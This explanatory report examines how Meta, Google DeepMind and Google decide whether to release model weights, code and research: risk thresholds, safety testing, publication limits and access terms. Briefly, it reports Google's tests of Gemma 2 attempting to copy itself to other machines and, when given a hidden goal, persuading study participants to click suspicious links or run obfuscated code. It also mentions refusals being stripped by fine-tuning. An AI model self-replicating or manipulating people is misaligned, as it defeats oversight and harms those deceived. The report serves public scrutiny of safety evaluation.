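The Llama 3 uplift studies tested the model as a helpful assistant but left out what an attacker could do by retraining it. In its 2026 framework, Meta promises to close that gap. If Meta plans to keep a model closed, its testers must assume an attacker who can only send it requests, however cunning. If it plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model on Meta's servers, they must also assume an attacker who can train it further. Before such a release, Meta promises to train the model itself on dangerous subjects to estimate the most that anyone could get out of it.

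How Meta releases a model matters most for the risks of hacking and of chemical and biological weapons. Meta expects loss of control to be about equally likely however it deploys a model, even if only its own staff use it.

Hacking has the most definite threshold. Meta starts with simple challenges, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine or solving a puzzle from a past hacking competition. It sorts these into categories and gives the model ten attempts at each challenge. The score, called pass@10, is the probability that at least one of the ten attempts succeeds. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category, Meta rates its hacking risk as moderate or lower and need not test further. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it in that form until it has run a harder set of tests. (One sentence of the framework has this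 rule back to front, but the sentences around it leave no doubt.)

In a hypothetical case with invented scores, a model's best category score is 60 per cent when it runs as Meta would serve it, with the usual tools and supporting software, and 78 per cent after testers fine-tune it on hacking problems. If Meta means to offer the model only through its own products, the 60 per cent score counts, and Meta can release it without the harder tests. If Meta means to publish the weights, the 78 per cent score counts and the harder tests become compulsory, because anyone could then fine-tune the model as the testers did.

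The jump from 60 to 78 could come from a small improvement in the model's success rate per attempt. If all the challenges were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt would have a pass@10 score of 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. A score of 60 per cent would then require a success rate of about 9 per cent per attempt, the 75 per cent threshold about 13, and 78 per cent about 14. Real challenges differ in difficulty, so the true figures would vary, but near the threshold a modest amount of fine-tuning could determine whether a model reaches it. The result therefore depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Meta promises a generous computing allowance for tests in which the model works as an agent, but it sets no minimum for the fine-tuning.

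The harder tests look more like real attacks. In one, the model must break into a network of several machines with standard defences, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and reach its goal. Succeeding even once in ten attempts without setting off an alarm would earn a high rating. Producing working code for an agent that exploits a critical flaw in popular software would also earn one. If the hypothetical model failed all these tests, Meta could still publish its weights.

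If the model were rated high risk, Meta would have to bring the risk down to moderate, and this is where open and closed releases differ most. For a closed model, the framework lists filters, usage limits, identity checks and monitoring. None of these applies to a downloaded copy. Meta has also promised to judge its safeguards against people who can fine-tune the model, and by that standard trained refusals count for little. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems more promising, since an attacker would then have to supply the missing knowledge. On a strict reading, though, a high rating comes close to ruling out an open release. If Wang's account is right, that would explain why Meta kept the model closed in April, because it could contain the biological risk only on its own servers.

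The framework is weaker on biology, the subject Wang singled out. Its one numerical example concerns a high-risk model's answers to BioTIER, a set of questions about information that could support the development of biological weapons. At least 80 per cent of the answers must be refusals or otherwise safe. When testers use a typical set of tricks to get round the refusals, the minimum falls to 40 per cent, so a model could answer up to 60 per cent of the questions unsafely and still pass. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier releases. They measure how often a model refuses, and the framework gives no matching figure for a model that somebody has retrained to stop refusing.

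### What changed between April and October

Meta's own explanation is extra safety training. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open had additional training to make it more robust against misuse when it runs without the filters that surround Meta's products. This was sensible, because many people will use the model as they find it, and the training should stop careless or casual misuse. It helps less against the attacker described in Meta's own framework. On the day of the release, Meta also supplied a version of TorchTitan, its training toolkit, that developers could use to fine-tune the new model. The toolkit has plenty of legitimate uses, and skilled people would have managed without it, but its availability makes resistance to retraining the most important property. In its announcement, Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but does not say whether they held up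 after retraining.

The version Meta opened was also different from the April model, whose early training prompted Wang's warning. Meta built the later version for coding and for working as an agent, so it may have less knowledge of biology. Meta did not say so in its October announcement, however, and specializing in code does not lower the risk of hacking. Meta could settle much of the question about biology by publishing both models' scores on the same biological tests, taken before it added safeguards.

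A third change was that Meta had a better model to sell, Muse Wonder, which it had released three days before Muse Spark Open. Meta offers its closed models to developers through an API, and Zuckerberg's essay describes an auction for people who want to pay for more computing power. The company's interests have therefore shifted since 2024, when Zuckerberg could say that giving Llama away cost it little revenue. He also played down the value of a lead then, arguing that competition was so close that no single release would give up a lasting one. But in August 2026 he wrote that although innovations spread within months, people want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was writing about America's lead over other countries, but the same reasoning applies to Meta's lead over OpenAI.

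Wang's phrase "both safety and capabilities" fits this reading but doesn't prove it, because more capable models are both more dangerous and worth more to their owner. Meta opened its August model only after launching two later ones, version 1.3 and Muse Wonder, and it withheld the weights of both. A company protecting its lead would do this. So might a company worried about misuse, if its older model were less dangerous, but one would then expect it to publish evidence of that with the release.

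Competition from China explains why Meta wanted to release an open model. Wang said that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and regards foreign adoption of its core principles as a good thing. In his essay, Zuckerberg complains that foreign labs have an advantage because American ones must comply with many more restrictions on training data, and he opposes banning foreign open models. But all this was equally true in April, when Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though Zuckerberg was already promising open models. Competition gives Meta a reason to accept more risk without making a model any less useful for making a weapon.

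Meta may also have changed its release rules. In October it said that it had evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", the third name for these rules in under two years. In the announcement, Meta did not say whether the thresholds had changed too, so it is unclear whether the 75 per cent trigger and the BioTIER figures applied to Muse Spark Open. The April version commits Meta to explaining every change in a log attached to the document, so any loosening should be recorded there. Constantin also points out that opening a weaker model while closing a stronger one suits the EU's exemption for open models, though the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

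The two changes with good evidence are safety training and the arrival of Muse Wonder. Wonder's arrival better explains the timing, because Meta could have given any earlier version more safety training if a lack of it had been the only obstacle.

### What Meta has made public

In April Meta promised a report on the safety tests for every frontier model it releases, open or closed, and it published the first with Muse Spark. The framework requires Meta to update the report promptly when it opens a closed model, because users then have new ways to alter the model. Each report must cover the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for the release decision, though Meta may leave out trade secrets.

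On the day it released Muse Spark Open, Meta published a model card on Hugging Face with what it called detailed results, and a separate document on how it had run the benchmarks. It said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". This probably complies with the framework, which calls for reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". But releasing the weights before the report is unfortunate, because Meta cannot recall them if outside experts then find a flaw in its safety case.

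However, outsiders have the weights, which allow a better check than any report. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune Muse Spark Open on hacking problems and measure how much its score rises. An independent laboratory could do the same for biology, under proper precautions, and compare its results with Meta's.

The licence matters less for safety. Meta says the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so some presumably have to pay or ask permission. According to Mixpeek, people must also log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions before downloading the model. Llama 2 had a similar requirement, which did not stop Chinese military researchers from using Llama models. Glimmer's Apache licence has no commercial limits, presumably because a 30-billion-weight model is worth less to Meta's competitors.

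### Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument

In his August essay, Zuckerberg tried to justify all these decisions with one argument. He argued that no single AI system can be good for everybody, because people want different things and any one system must put some values ahead of others. He concluded that safety has to come from many people and institutions with powerful AI checking one another, much as they do in a democracy or a market. For example, he said that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now.

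A trial is an unusually orderly contest, which limits the comparison. It has two sides, a judge, and rules that give each side a chance to answer. An attacker with a virus chooses the time and place, and the victims may not know they are under attack.

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest on hacking. He argues that if everyone has an AI that finds flaws, people will repair systems faster than criminals can break into them, and that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people inspect it. He cites Hugging Face, which had recently used openly available models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. He may well be right in the long run, especially if AI makes it easy to prove that software is free of certain flaws. The danger is in the short run, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine, and many hospitals and water companies are slow to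 install updates.

He largely concedes this. He proposes that labs give governments early versions of each model while it is still in training, and send engineers to help them repair critical systems before the public gets access. This is in effect a staged release that gives defenders access first. He also accepts that the US government might need a period of advantage with the most advanced systems, and that a slower release may sometimes be safer. He still disagrees with more cautious people about how long the wait should be and who can impose it. He thinks that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign labs take the lead, and he wants close cooperation with government instead of a fixed review period.

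He makes the same concession when he discusses law enforcement. He repeats his 2024 argument about defenders' greater computing power, but now adds that "in some cases they'll have more advanced models as well", which is possible only if somebody withholds those models from everyone else.

He is more tentative about biological weapons, and his argument is weaker. He notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He would rather control physical materials and speed up the approval of new treatments than restrict knowledge. Controls on materials are a good idea whatever one thinks of open models. But he also says that if harmful examples emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". That plan is reasonable for a closed model but not for released weights, for the reason the two US senators gave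 him in 2023. Jack Clark's objection about undiscovered abilities also applies. He doesn't mention in the essay that, according to his chief AI officer, Muse Spark had triggered warnings about this risk a few months earlier.

Zuckerberg also raises the possibility that AI may learn to improve itself. He imagines a system that gets 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity and could outweigh everyone else combined. His remedy is for Meta and others to build enough computing capacity that the significant majority of AI works on people's own goals. That protects the balance only if the improvements reach everybody's systems quickly. If one lab keeps them to itself, even for a short time, its system could match the rest of the world's AI while using only about 1 per cent of the total computing power.

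He therefore calls it the most dangerous scenario when leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that he repeated the point in a September interview, calling the practice "quite dangerous". Five weeks later Wang announced that Meta would generally not open its best models, and Constantin described the two positions as close to opposite. That description is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg was complaining about models that labs do not release in any form, and Meta did launch Muse Wonder, although it did not release the weights.

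Constantin's criticism is stronger against the essay's larger claim that Meta is handing power to individuals. Meta decides what Muse Wonder refuses to do, what it costs and when it stops working. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what users do, and agents that follow each person's values instead of the company's. Those would be valuable, but their users would still depend on Meta's permission, much as Zuckerberg once complained that Meta depended on Apple's. Muse Spark Open does give people the independence he describes, but Meta says it is weaker than the company's best model.

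## Google DeepMind's tighter review of research papers

By 2025, scientists at Google DeepMind were complaining that the lab had made it much harder to publish research, for commercial reasons. Google had formed the lab in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London AI company it bought in 2014, with Google Brain, its other large research group. Both groups were known for their published research.

### What the scientists said

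The Financial Times first reported the tighter review on 1 April 2025. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind was delaying papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) by six months if it considered them "strategic", as Mora recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that, according to three former scientists, DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed Google's Gemini models doing worse than rivals such as OpenAI's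 GPT-4.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked some papers revealing vulnerabilities in other AI systems because it did not want to appear "hostile". According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the unpublished work included research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. It also said that it published hundreds of papers a year and that knowing early what they could publish saved researchers wasted effort, Berkowitz reports in *Shifting Tides*. *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls* mentions that the company had a responsible disclosure policy for security findings. Under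 such a policy, researchers tell the maker of a flawed system first and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish.

The scientists alleged, roughly, that Google DeepMind held back the few papers that competitors would most want to read. A laboratory can do that and still publish hundreds of others, so the number of papers it publishes doesn't disprove the complaint.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, had already made a similar complaint under his own name when he left for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had published only because he was willing to "force my way through". He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his immediate managers, but kept the details of his complaints private. His move to a competitor is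 a reason for some caution, but his account fits what the anonymous sources said a month later.

Nolan's August 2026 account describes the rules as the Financial Times did and mentions no relaxation. That month Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stopped running the laboratory and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's Californian headquarters, took over and reports directly to Google's chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said DeepMind was losing some of its independence, while Google said it would keep its research autonomy. If the engineers are right, commercial interests will probably influence the review of papers at least as much as they do now.

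### How a paper can be dangerous

A paper can do harm only if a reader understands it and has the means to use it. In that respect it is less dangerous than model weights, which anyone with enough hardware can run. But a good method in a paper also works on later, stronger models, and its inventors cannot attach safeguards to it.

The most obvious risk is that a paper teaches a harmful method. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2 after OpenAI withheld the full model in 2019. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same. OpenAI had already explained its approach, even though it kept back the weights.

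A paper can also help readers by showing that something is possible, even if it doesn't explain how. Researchers spend much of their time on approaches that fail, so a reader who knows that one approach worked can concentrate on it. This risk is hard to prevent because a product launch reveals the same information. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 was enough for Google to declare a "code red" and start catching up.

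Finally, a paper can reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys in that building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publishing such a flaw was normal in his own field.

How much a published paper adds to the danger depends on who reads it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state laboratory has a 90 per cent chance of finding a method by itself and would certainly have a working one if the paper were published, a gain of 10 percentage points. A competent criminal gang might go from 5 per cent to 50 per cent, a gain of 45 points, and an amateur from zero to 1 per cent. The gang gains most, although the state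 laboratory remains the most capable attacker.

Releasing code with a paper helps less skilled people most, since an expert could reconstruct it from the paper. Releasing weights helps most those who cannot afford to train a model. Leaving out the code therefore keeps amateurs from using a method for a while, though other researchers often publish their own version.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument, and some replies

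Published research can help defenders as well as attackers. Computer security researchers generally publish the flaws they find, after warning the software's maker. Shevlane and Dafoe, both then at Oxford, explained why this tends to work. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that people in AI had reached the same conclusion about publishing without checking whether these conditions held in their own field.

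They mainly doubted that the flaws could be patched. AI systems imitate people, so people who misuse them often exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. The "flaw" was people's trust in a voice they know, which no software update can remove and few people would want to lose.

Shevlane and Dafoe gave two reasons to doubt the common argument that defenders can rely on software to detect AI-made text or speech. First, an attacker with a copy of the detector can run it on their own output and use only what passes. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles left after such filtering were harder to detect, unless the detector was also trained on many of them. Second, even a reliable detector may be impractical, because catching a caller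 who imitates a chief executive's voice could mean monitoring everyone's calls and tolerating false alarms.

They also compared what attackers and defenders would have known without the paper. Defenders are often large technology companies whose many AI researchers could probably have found the idea themselves, while many attackers could not, so publication may teach attackers more. They tentatively concluded that, on security grounds alone, publishing would do net harm in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They left open whether the other benefits of science would outweigh this harm.

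Rowan Zellers, who led the team that had released Grover, took the opposite view. He argued that malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, and that defenders needed one to study. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's caution because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, and argued that this made openness more necessary. Shevlane and Dafoe answer Zellers's first argument by saying that all potential wrongdoers count, including the many who are less capable than a state. The gang in the example above matters as much as the state laboratory, and Zellers's argument covers only the laboratory.

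They were less convincing about the familiar defence that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ignore it and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That is a sensible way to choose a rule for everybody, since otherwise each laboratory can excuse itself by pointing to the others. But it doesn't predict well what one laboratory will achieve by holding back, since DeepMind protects nobody by withholding a method that five competitors publish.

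The balance has also changed since 2020, because AI systems have become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which can be patched. A paper on using AI to find such flaws lets a software maker search its own code before attackers do, although many organisations are slow to install the repairs. For biology, the original argument still looks strong. As Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out, some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so a paper that helps someone make one may offer defenders little. A single policy for all AI papers therefore makes little sense.

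Carlini's own subject, flaws in AI models themselves, falls somewhere between the two. He thinks this research should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and no single organisation will work everything out. The maker of a closed model can change it quickly after a warning, which favours publishing. Some flaws may come from the way these models work, though, and no quick patch will remove those, so a short delay before publication would not help much. Businesses building products on a flawed model also still need to know about the flaw.

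### Protecting a lead or preventing misuse

The six-month embargo fits a commercial motive much better than a safety one, since six months is a useful head start over competitors. By all accounts the embargo depends on whether a paper is strategic, and nobody has described a repair or a defence that would end it. Security researchers also delay publication, but they do it to let the maker repair the flaw. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, told Shevlane and Dafoe that these researchers often wait only about a month.

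In most cases, safety is not a plausible reason for holding back results that make Gemini look bad. An attacker learns nothing useful from a table showing that GPT-4 scores higher than Gemini. A paper showing how to break Gemini's safeguards would be an exception, but a disclosure policy already covers that.

The blocked work on OpenAI's models is harder to classify. Safety is a possible motive, because publishing a flaw in a competitor's product could help attackers. But DeepMind could have warned OpenAI, waited and then published, as its own policy provides. A wish to protect Google's lead doesn't explain the decision well either, because the paper would have embarrassed a rival. DeepMind reportedly feared seeming hostile, which suggests it wanted to avoid a quarrel, perhaps one in which OpenAI's researchers would start publishing Gemini's flaws.

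DeepMind could have added the extra approvals for any reason, since a careful check for misuse would need them too. Carlini's complaint suggests that the reviewers were looking for risks to the company's image and legal position, because he wanted papers without "the puff of a PR release" or the hedging of a legal brief.

DeepMind continued to publish research on dangerous AI abilities. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a March 2025 framework for evaluating how well AI systems can carry out every phase of a cyberattack, and an April 2025 paper on the risks of highly capable AI. Both probably help defenders more than attackers, so even reviewers worried about misuse could have approved them. But their publication shows that the restrictions were not a general ban on safety research.

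The reports support a commercial motive for the embargo and a concern for reputation behind most of the other restrictions. But this evidence is biased, because the scientists who spoke to the newspaper were unhappy about commercial control. A researcher whose managers stopped a paper because it would help someone build a weapon might have agreed with them and kept quiet, so DeepMind may withhold some hazardous work that nobody outside the company has heard about.

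### What the secrecy costs

One researcher told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish is "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some left DeepMind over it.

It is less clear how many people DeepMind has lost this way. Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff through public information, found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. In the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But staff also mentioned better pay, falling morale and shares in competitors about to go public, and The Decoder's *DeepMind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* adds bureaucracy and limited access to Google's own chips. Of those who left in the latest 12 months, 14 per cent went to OpenAI, which had withheld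 even the size of GPT-4, so they were probably not looking for freedom to publish. Another 25 per cent went to Anthropic. Carlini chose it partly because it seemed to share his views on publishing security research, though he admitted that he had received special assurances.

Withholding research also harms science, because other laboratories cannot repeat an experiment they have never heard of and may spend months rediscovering its result. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold is an imperfect example, because the reported embargo concerned generative AI and its commercial uses.

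Selective publication does more damage than delay. If DeepMind publishes only the comparisons in which Gemini does better, readers will overestimate Gemini even if every published result is correct. They cannot correct for this because they don't know how many comparisons are missing.

The same problem affects claims about safety. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an open letter posted by the campaign group PauseAI (2025), they asked DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model. The first request matters because a company could otherwise call a public release a trial and postpone the report. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) notes that Meta's account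 of Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's report, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3. It published a report on dangerous abilities at launch, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access, and obtained assessments from independent firms including Apollo Research. Outside testing is a good partial substitute for open research because testers can examine a model without its maker publishing trade secrets. But Google chooses the firms, and other scientists cannot repeat their tests under the same conditions.

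Employees are another source of information, and until recently Google restricted what they could say too. Many DeepMind staff had signed agreements not to disparage the company, even after leaving. One employee told the Washington Post that speaking out is often the only way the public learns of harms (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). In November 2026 a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Google has also changed its contracts for new employees, but Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that researchers want the old ones amended too. They have good reason, since a later executive could withdraw the promise, and it does not cover current employees.

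## Google's AlphaFold 3 and Gemma: two ways of letting outsiders download a model

Eleven months before the reports about DeepMind's rules for papers, Nature published the laboratory's paper on AlphaFold 3 without the model's code. AlphaFold 3 predicts how the molecules in living things fit together. Scientists protested, and six months after publication DeepMind let them download the code and apply for the weights. Google releases its Gemma language models much more freely. Anyone can download them, and the terms of use have become looser as the models have improved.

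### AlphaFold 3 in Nature

A protein is a long chain that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. AlphaFold 2, released with open code in 2021, predicts that shape. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins attach to DNA, RNA and small molecules, which matters for medicine because most drugs work by attaching to a protein. AlphaFold 3 starts with a random cloud of atoms and moves them in small steps towards a likely arrangement.

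Abramson, Adler and colleagues described the model in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, published on 8 May 2024. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind or at Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that uses AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. They published pseudocode, an outline of each step that a programmer would still have to turn into working software. They did not publish the program or the weights. Other scientists could use the model through a free web server, but only for non-commercial work.

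Within days, Stephanie Wankowicz of the University of California, San Francisco, and nine other scientists wrote an open letter that more than 1,000 scientists eventually signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that the server allowed only ten predictions a day. At that rate, testing 100,000 combinations of protein and molecule would take 27 years. The server also refused new drug-like molecules, although one of the AlphaFold 3 paper's central claims was that the model could predict how such molecules bind. Roland Dunbrack, one of the ten scientists who wrote the letter, had reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

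The letter accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had gained a journal's prestige for claims that outsiders could not reproduce. Some commenters on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) disagreed. One called the complaint ridiculous, because Google could have kept everything secret and charged for each prediction. Another preferred a paper without code to no paper. That is a fair reply about public access, but it doesn't excuse the gap in peer review, since DeepMind could have shown Dunbrack the code in confidence.

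Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor in chief, told Retraction Watch that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code. She said it weighs many factors, "including the potential implications for biosecurity", and works with the authors on alternatives such as pseudocode.

DeepMind soon promised an open version within six months, and partly kept that promise on 11 November 2024. Anyone could now download the code for non-commercial use. Abramson and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024) describes it as inference code, which runs a trained model but does not train a new one. Scientists had to apply for the weights. Tom (2024), writing on a university mailing list, put the wait for approval at two to three days.

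### Why DeepMind held back the code

AlphaFold 3 could in principle help someone make a toxin more harmful by letting them compare many variants on a computer and take only the most promising ones to the laboratory. They would still have to produce the toxin, and many people would probably fail at that.

DeepMind did look into the danger, and said when it announced the model that it had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry. The number shows some effort but doesn't indicate what the experts advised, and they could just as well have concluded that a full release was safe. The link between biosecurity and the missing code also came from Nature's editor. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from a society of American biochemists, doubts that DeepMind had ever given biosecurity as its own reason.

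DeepMind initially said that the server struck the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, which reprints part of Nature's news report. A drug company with its own copy of AlphaFold 3 could have competed directly with Isomorphic.

The conditions for getting the weights also suggest a commercial motive. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) lists universities, non-profit bodies, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies as eligible. Human Progress reports that at first only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights. Either way, the terms exclude companies. A biosecurity check would cover an applicant's project and laboratory, and a large drug company would pass it more easily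 than most journalists.

DeepMind also set its release date in response to criticism. If DeepMind had thought the code was dangerous in early May, nothing that happened in the next few days would have made the code safer.

The server's refusal of new molecules fits both a commercial and a biosecurity motive, because it would have hindered someone designing a drug as well as someone designing a poison. The pseudocode fits neither motive very well, because it helped competitors and any hostile government with good programmers. DeepMind probably had to publish it to appear in Nature. Commerce explains the restrictions much better than biosecurity does, though the experts may have influenced details that DeepMind has not made public.

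The restrictions have since loosened only a little. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* mentions a later server limit of 30 predictions a day. In July 2026 Google DeepMind still said its AlphaFold tools were for non-commercial research.

### Open copies within months

Other groups had started to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the pseudocode. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 at the end of August 2024, less than four months after the Nature paper. Chai Discovery, a start-up in San Francisco, followed in September with Chai-1. In a standard test of predicting how drug-like molecules bind to proteins, Chai-1 succeeded in 77 per cent of cases, against 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. In November, days after DeepMind's release, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, with its weights and training code, under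 a licence that allows commercial use. They reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's.

Wankowicz and colleagues had correctly predicted that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months. The delay wasted a good deal of scientists' time and was too short to protect anyone for long. DeepMind did not make its release depend on anyone using that time to prepare a defence, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

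A laboratory can still delay the spread of a capability by withholding its model. The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had expert staff and plenty of computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about people who can use an idea but could not have found it themselves. Many of those people could not have rebuilt the model, so they had to wait until somebody else published weights. Preventing the spread would require every other group capable of rebuilding the model to withhold its version too.

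If DeepMind's experts had found a serious danger, publishing at least an outline of their findings would have been more useful than keeping them private, because Baidu, Chai and the MIT group could have considered them when deciding whether to release weights. If the experts found little danger, publishing that would have removed a reason for secrecy.

Boltz-1 also reduced the commercial value of DeepMind's restrictions, since a drug company could now use it instead of AlphaFold 3.

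### How Google tests Gemma

Gemma is a family of language models small enough to run on a phone, a laptop or a single powerful graphics card. Google builds it from the same research as its closed Gemini models. In *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first version, Google DeepMind admitted that it could not stop bad actors from fine-tuning the model, regardless of its terms of use, and called the release irreversible. It released the model anyway because it expected a negligible effect on overall risk, given that larger systems were already available. It said that as capabilities advanced, it might test more thoroughly, release models in stages or find other ways to give access.

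| Version | Largest model | Licence | Published tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, early 2024 | 7 billion weights | Google's own terms | Mainly general safety benchmarks |
| Gemma 2, mid-2024 | 27 billion | Google's own terms | Hacking, finding flaws in code, self-copying, persuasion, knowledge about weapons |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | 27 billion | Google's own terms | Knowledge about weapons |
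| Gemma 4, April 2026 | 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | No scores for hacking or weapons |

Google published its fullest test results in *Gemma 2* (2024). To test hacking, Google gave the largest Gemma 2 model challenges that required breaking into a simulated server and retrieving a secret. The model solved 34 of 76 challenges in an easy public set, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma 2 also solved one of 13 in Google's own set and none of 13 based on Hack The Box, the service that Meta used in its Llama study.

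Another set of tasks tested whether the model could copy itself to other machines and pay for the computing it needed. The model completed 22 of 45 intermediate steps but none of the ten full tasks, and it failed even to install a Bitcoin wallet.

To test persuasion, Google recruited people online and told them that a chatbot would help them learn new things, but the chatbot had a hidden goal. Gemma 2 got 34 per cent of participants to click a suspicious link and 11 per cent to run code deliberately written to be hard to read. Google notes that participants probably trusted the setting because it was a study, and found no significant difference from the Gemini models. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because Google can watch for people using Gemini to deceive others but cannot do so with a downloaded Gemma.

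Google cut back to a "streamlined" set of safety evaluations for Gemma 3. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. Besides checks for ordinary harmful content, the report describes only multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Google concluded that Gemma 3 contained little knowledge of these dangers.

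Judging Gemma by Gemini's test results saves effort and works well while Gemini is clearly safe. If Gemini cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, a weaker Gemma presumably can't either. But if Gemini comes close, its results no longer show whether Gemma is safe, so Gemma needs its own tests. Gemini had begun to come close by mid-2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered Google's early warning for help with cyberattacks, although it had not reached the dangerous level.

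The shortcut also doesn't account for the difference in access. Outsiders can fine-tune Gemma however they like, and some have removed its trained refusals. None of the Gemma reports describes a test of a version retrained for an attack. Such a test was also the main thing missing from Meta's Llama 3 studies.

Gemma 4 is much more capable. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives its largest model 84 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 85 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Pro, one of Google's leading closed models in early 2025, scored 65 and 79 per cent. The comparison is rough because Gemma 4 could reason at length before answering. Still, Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because that model was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro.

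Google says Gemma 4 went through the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini. Its report gives results only for ordinary harmful content, such as hate speech and sexual material, on which Gemma 4 did better than Gemma 3. Google may well have tested it for hacking and weapons too, but without scores outsiders can't tell how close the model came to any limit. The lack of a hacking result is especially unfortunate because Gemma 4's Codeforces rating, a measure of skill in competitive programming, is 2,150, up from 110 for Gemma 3.

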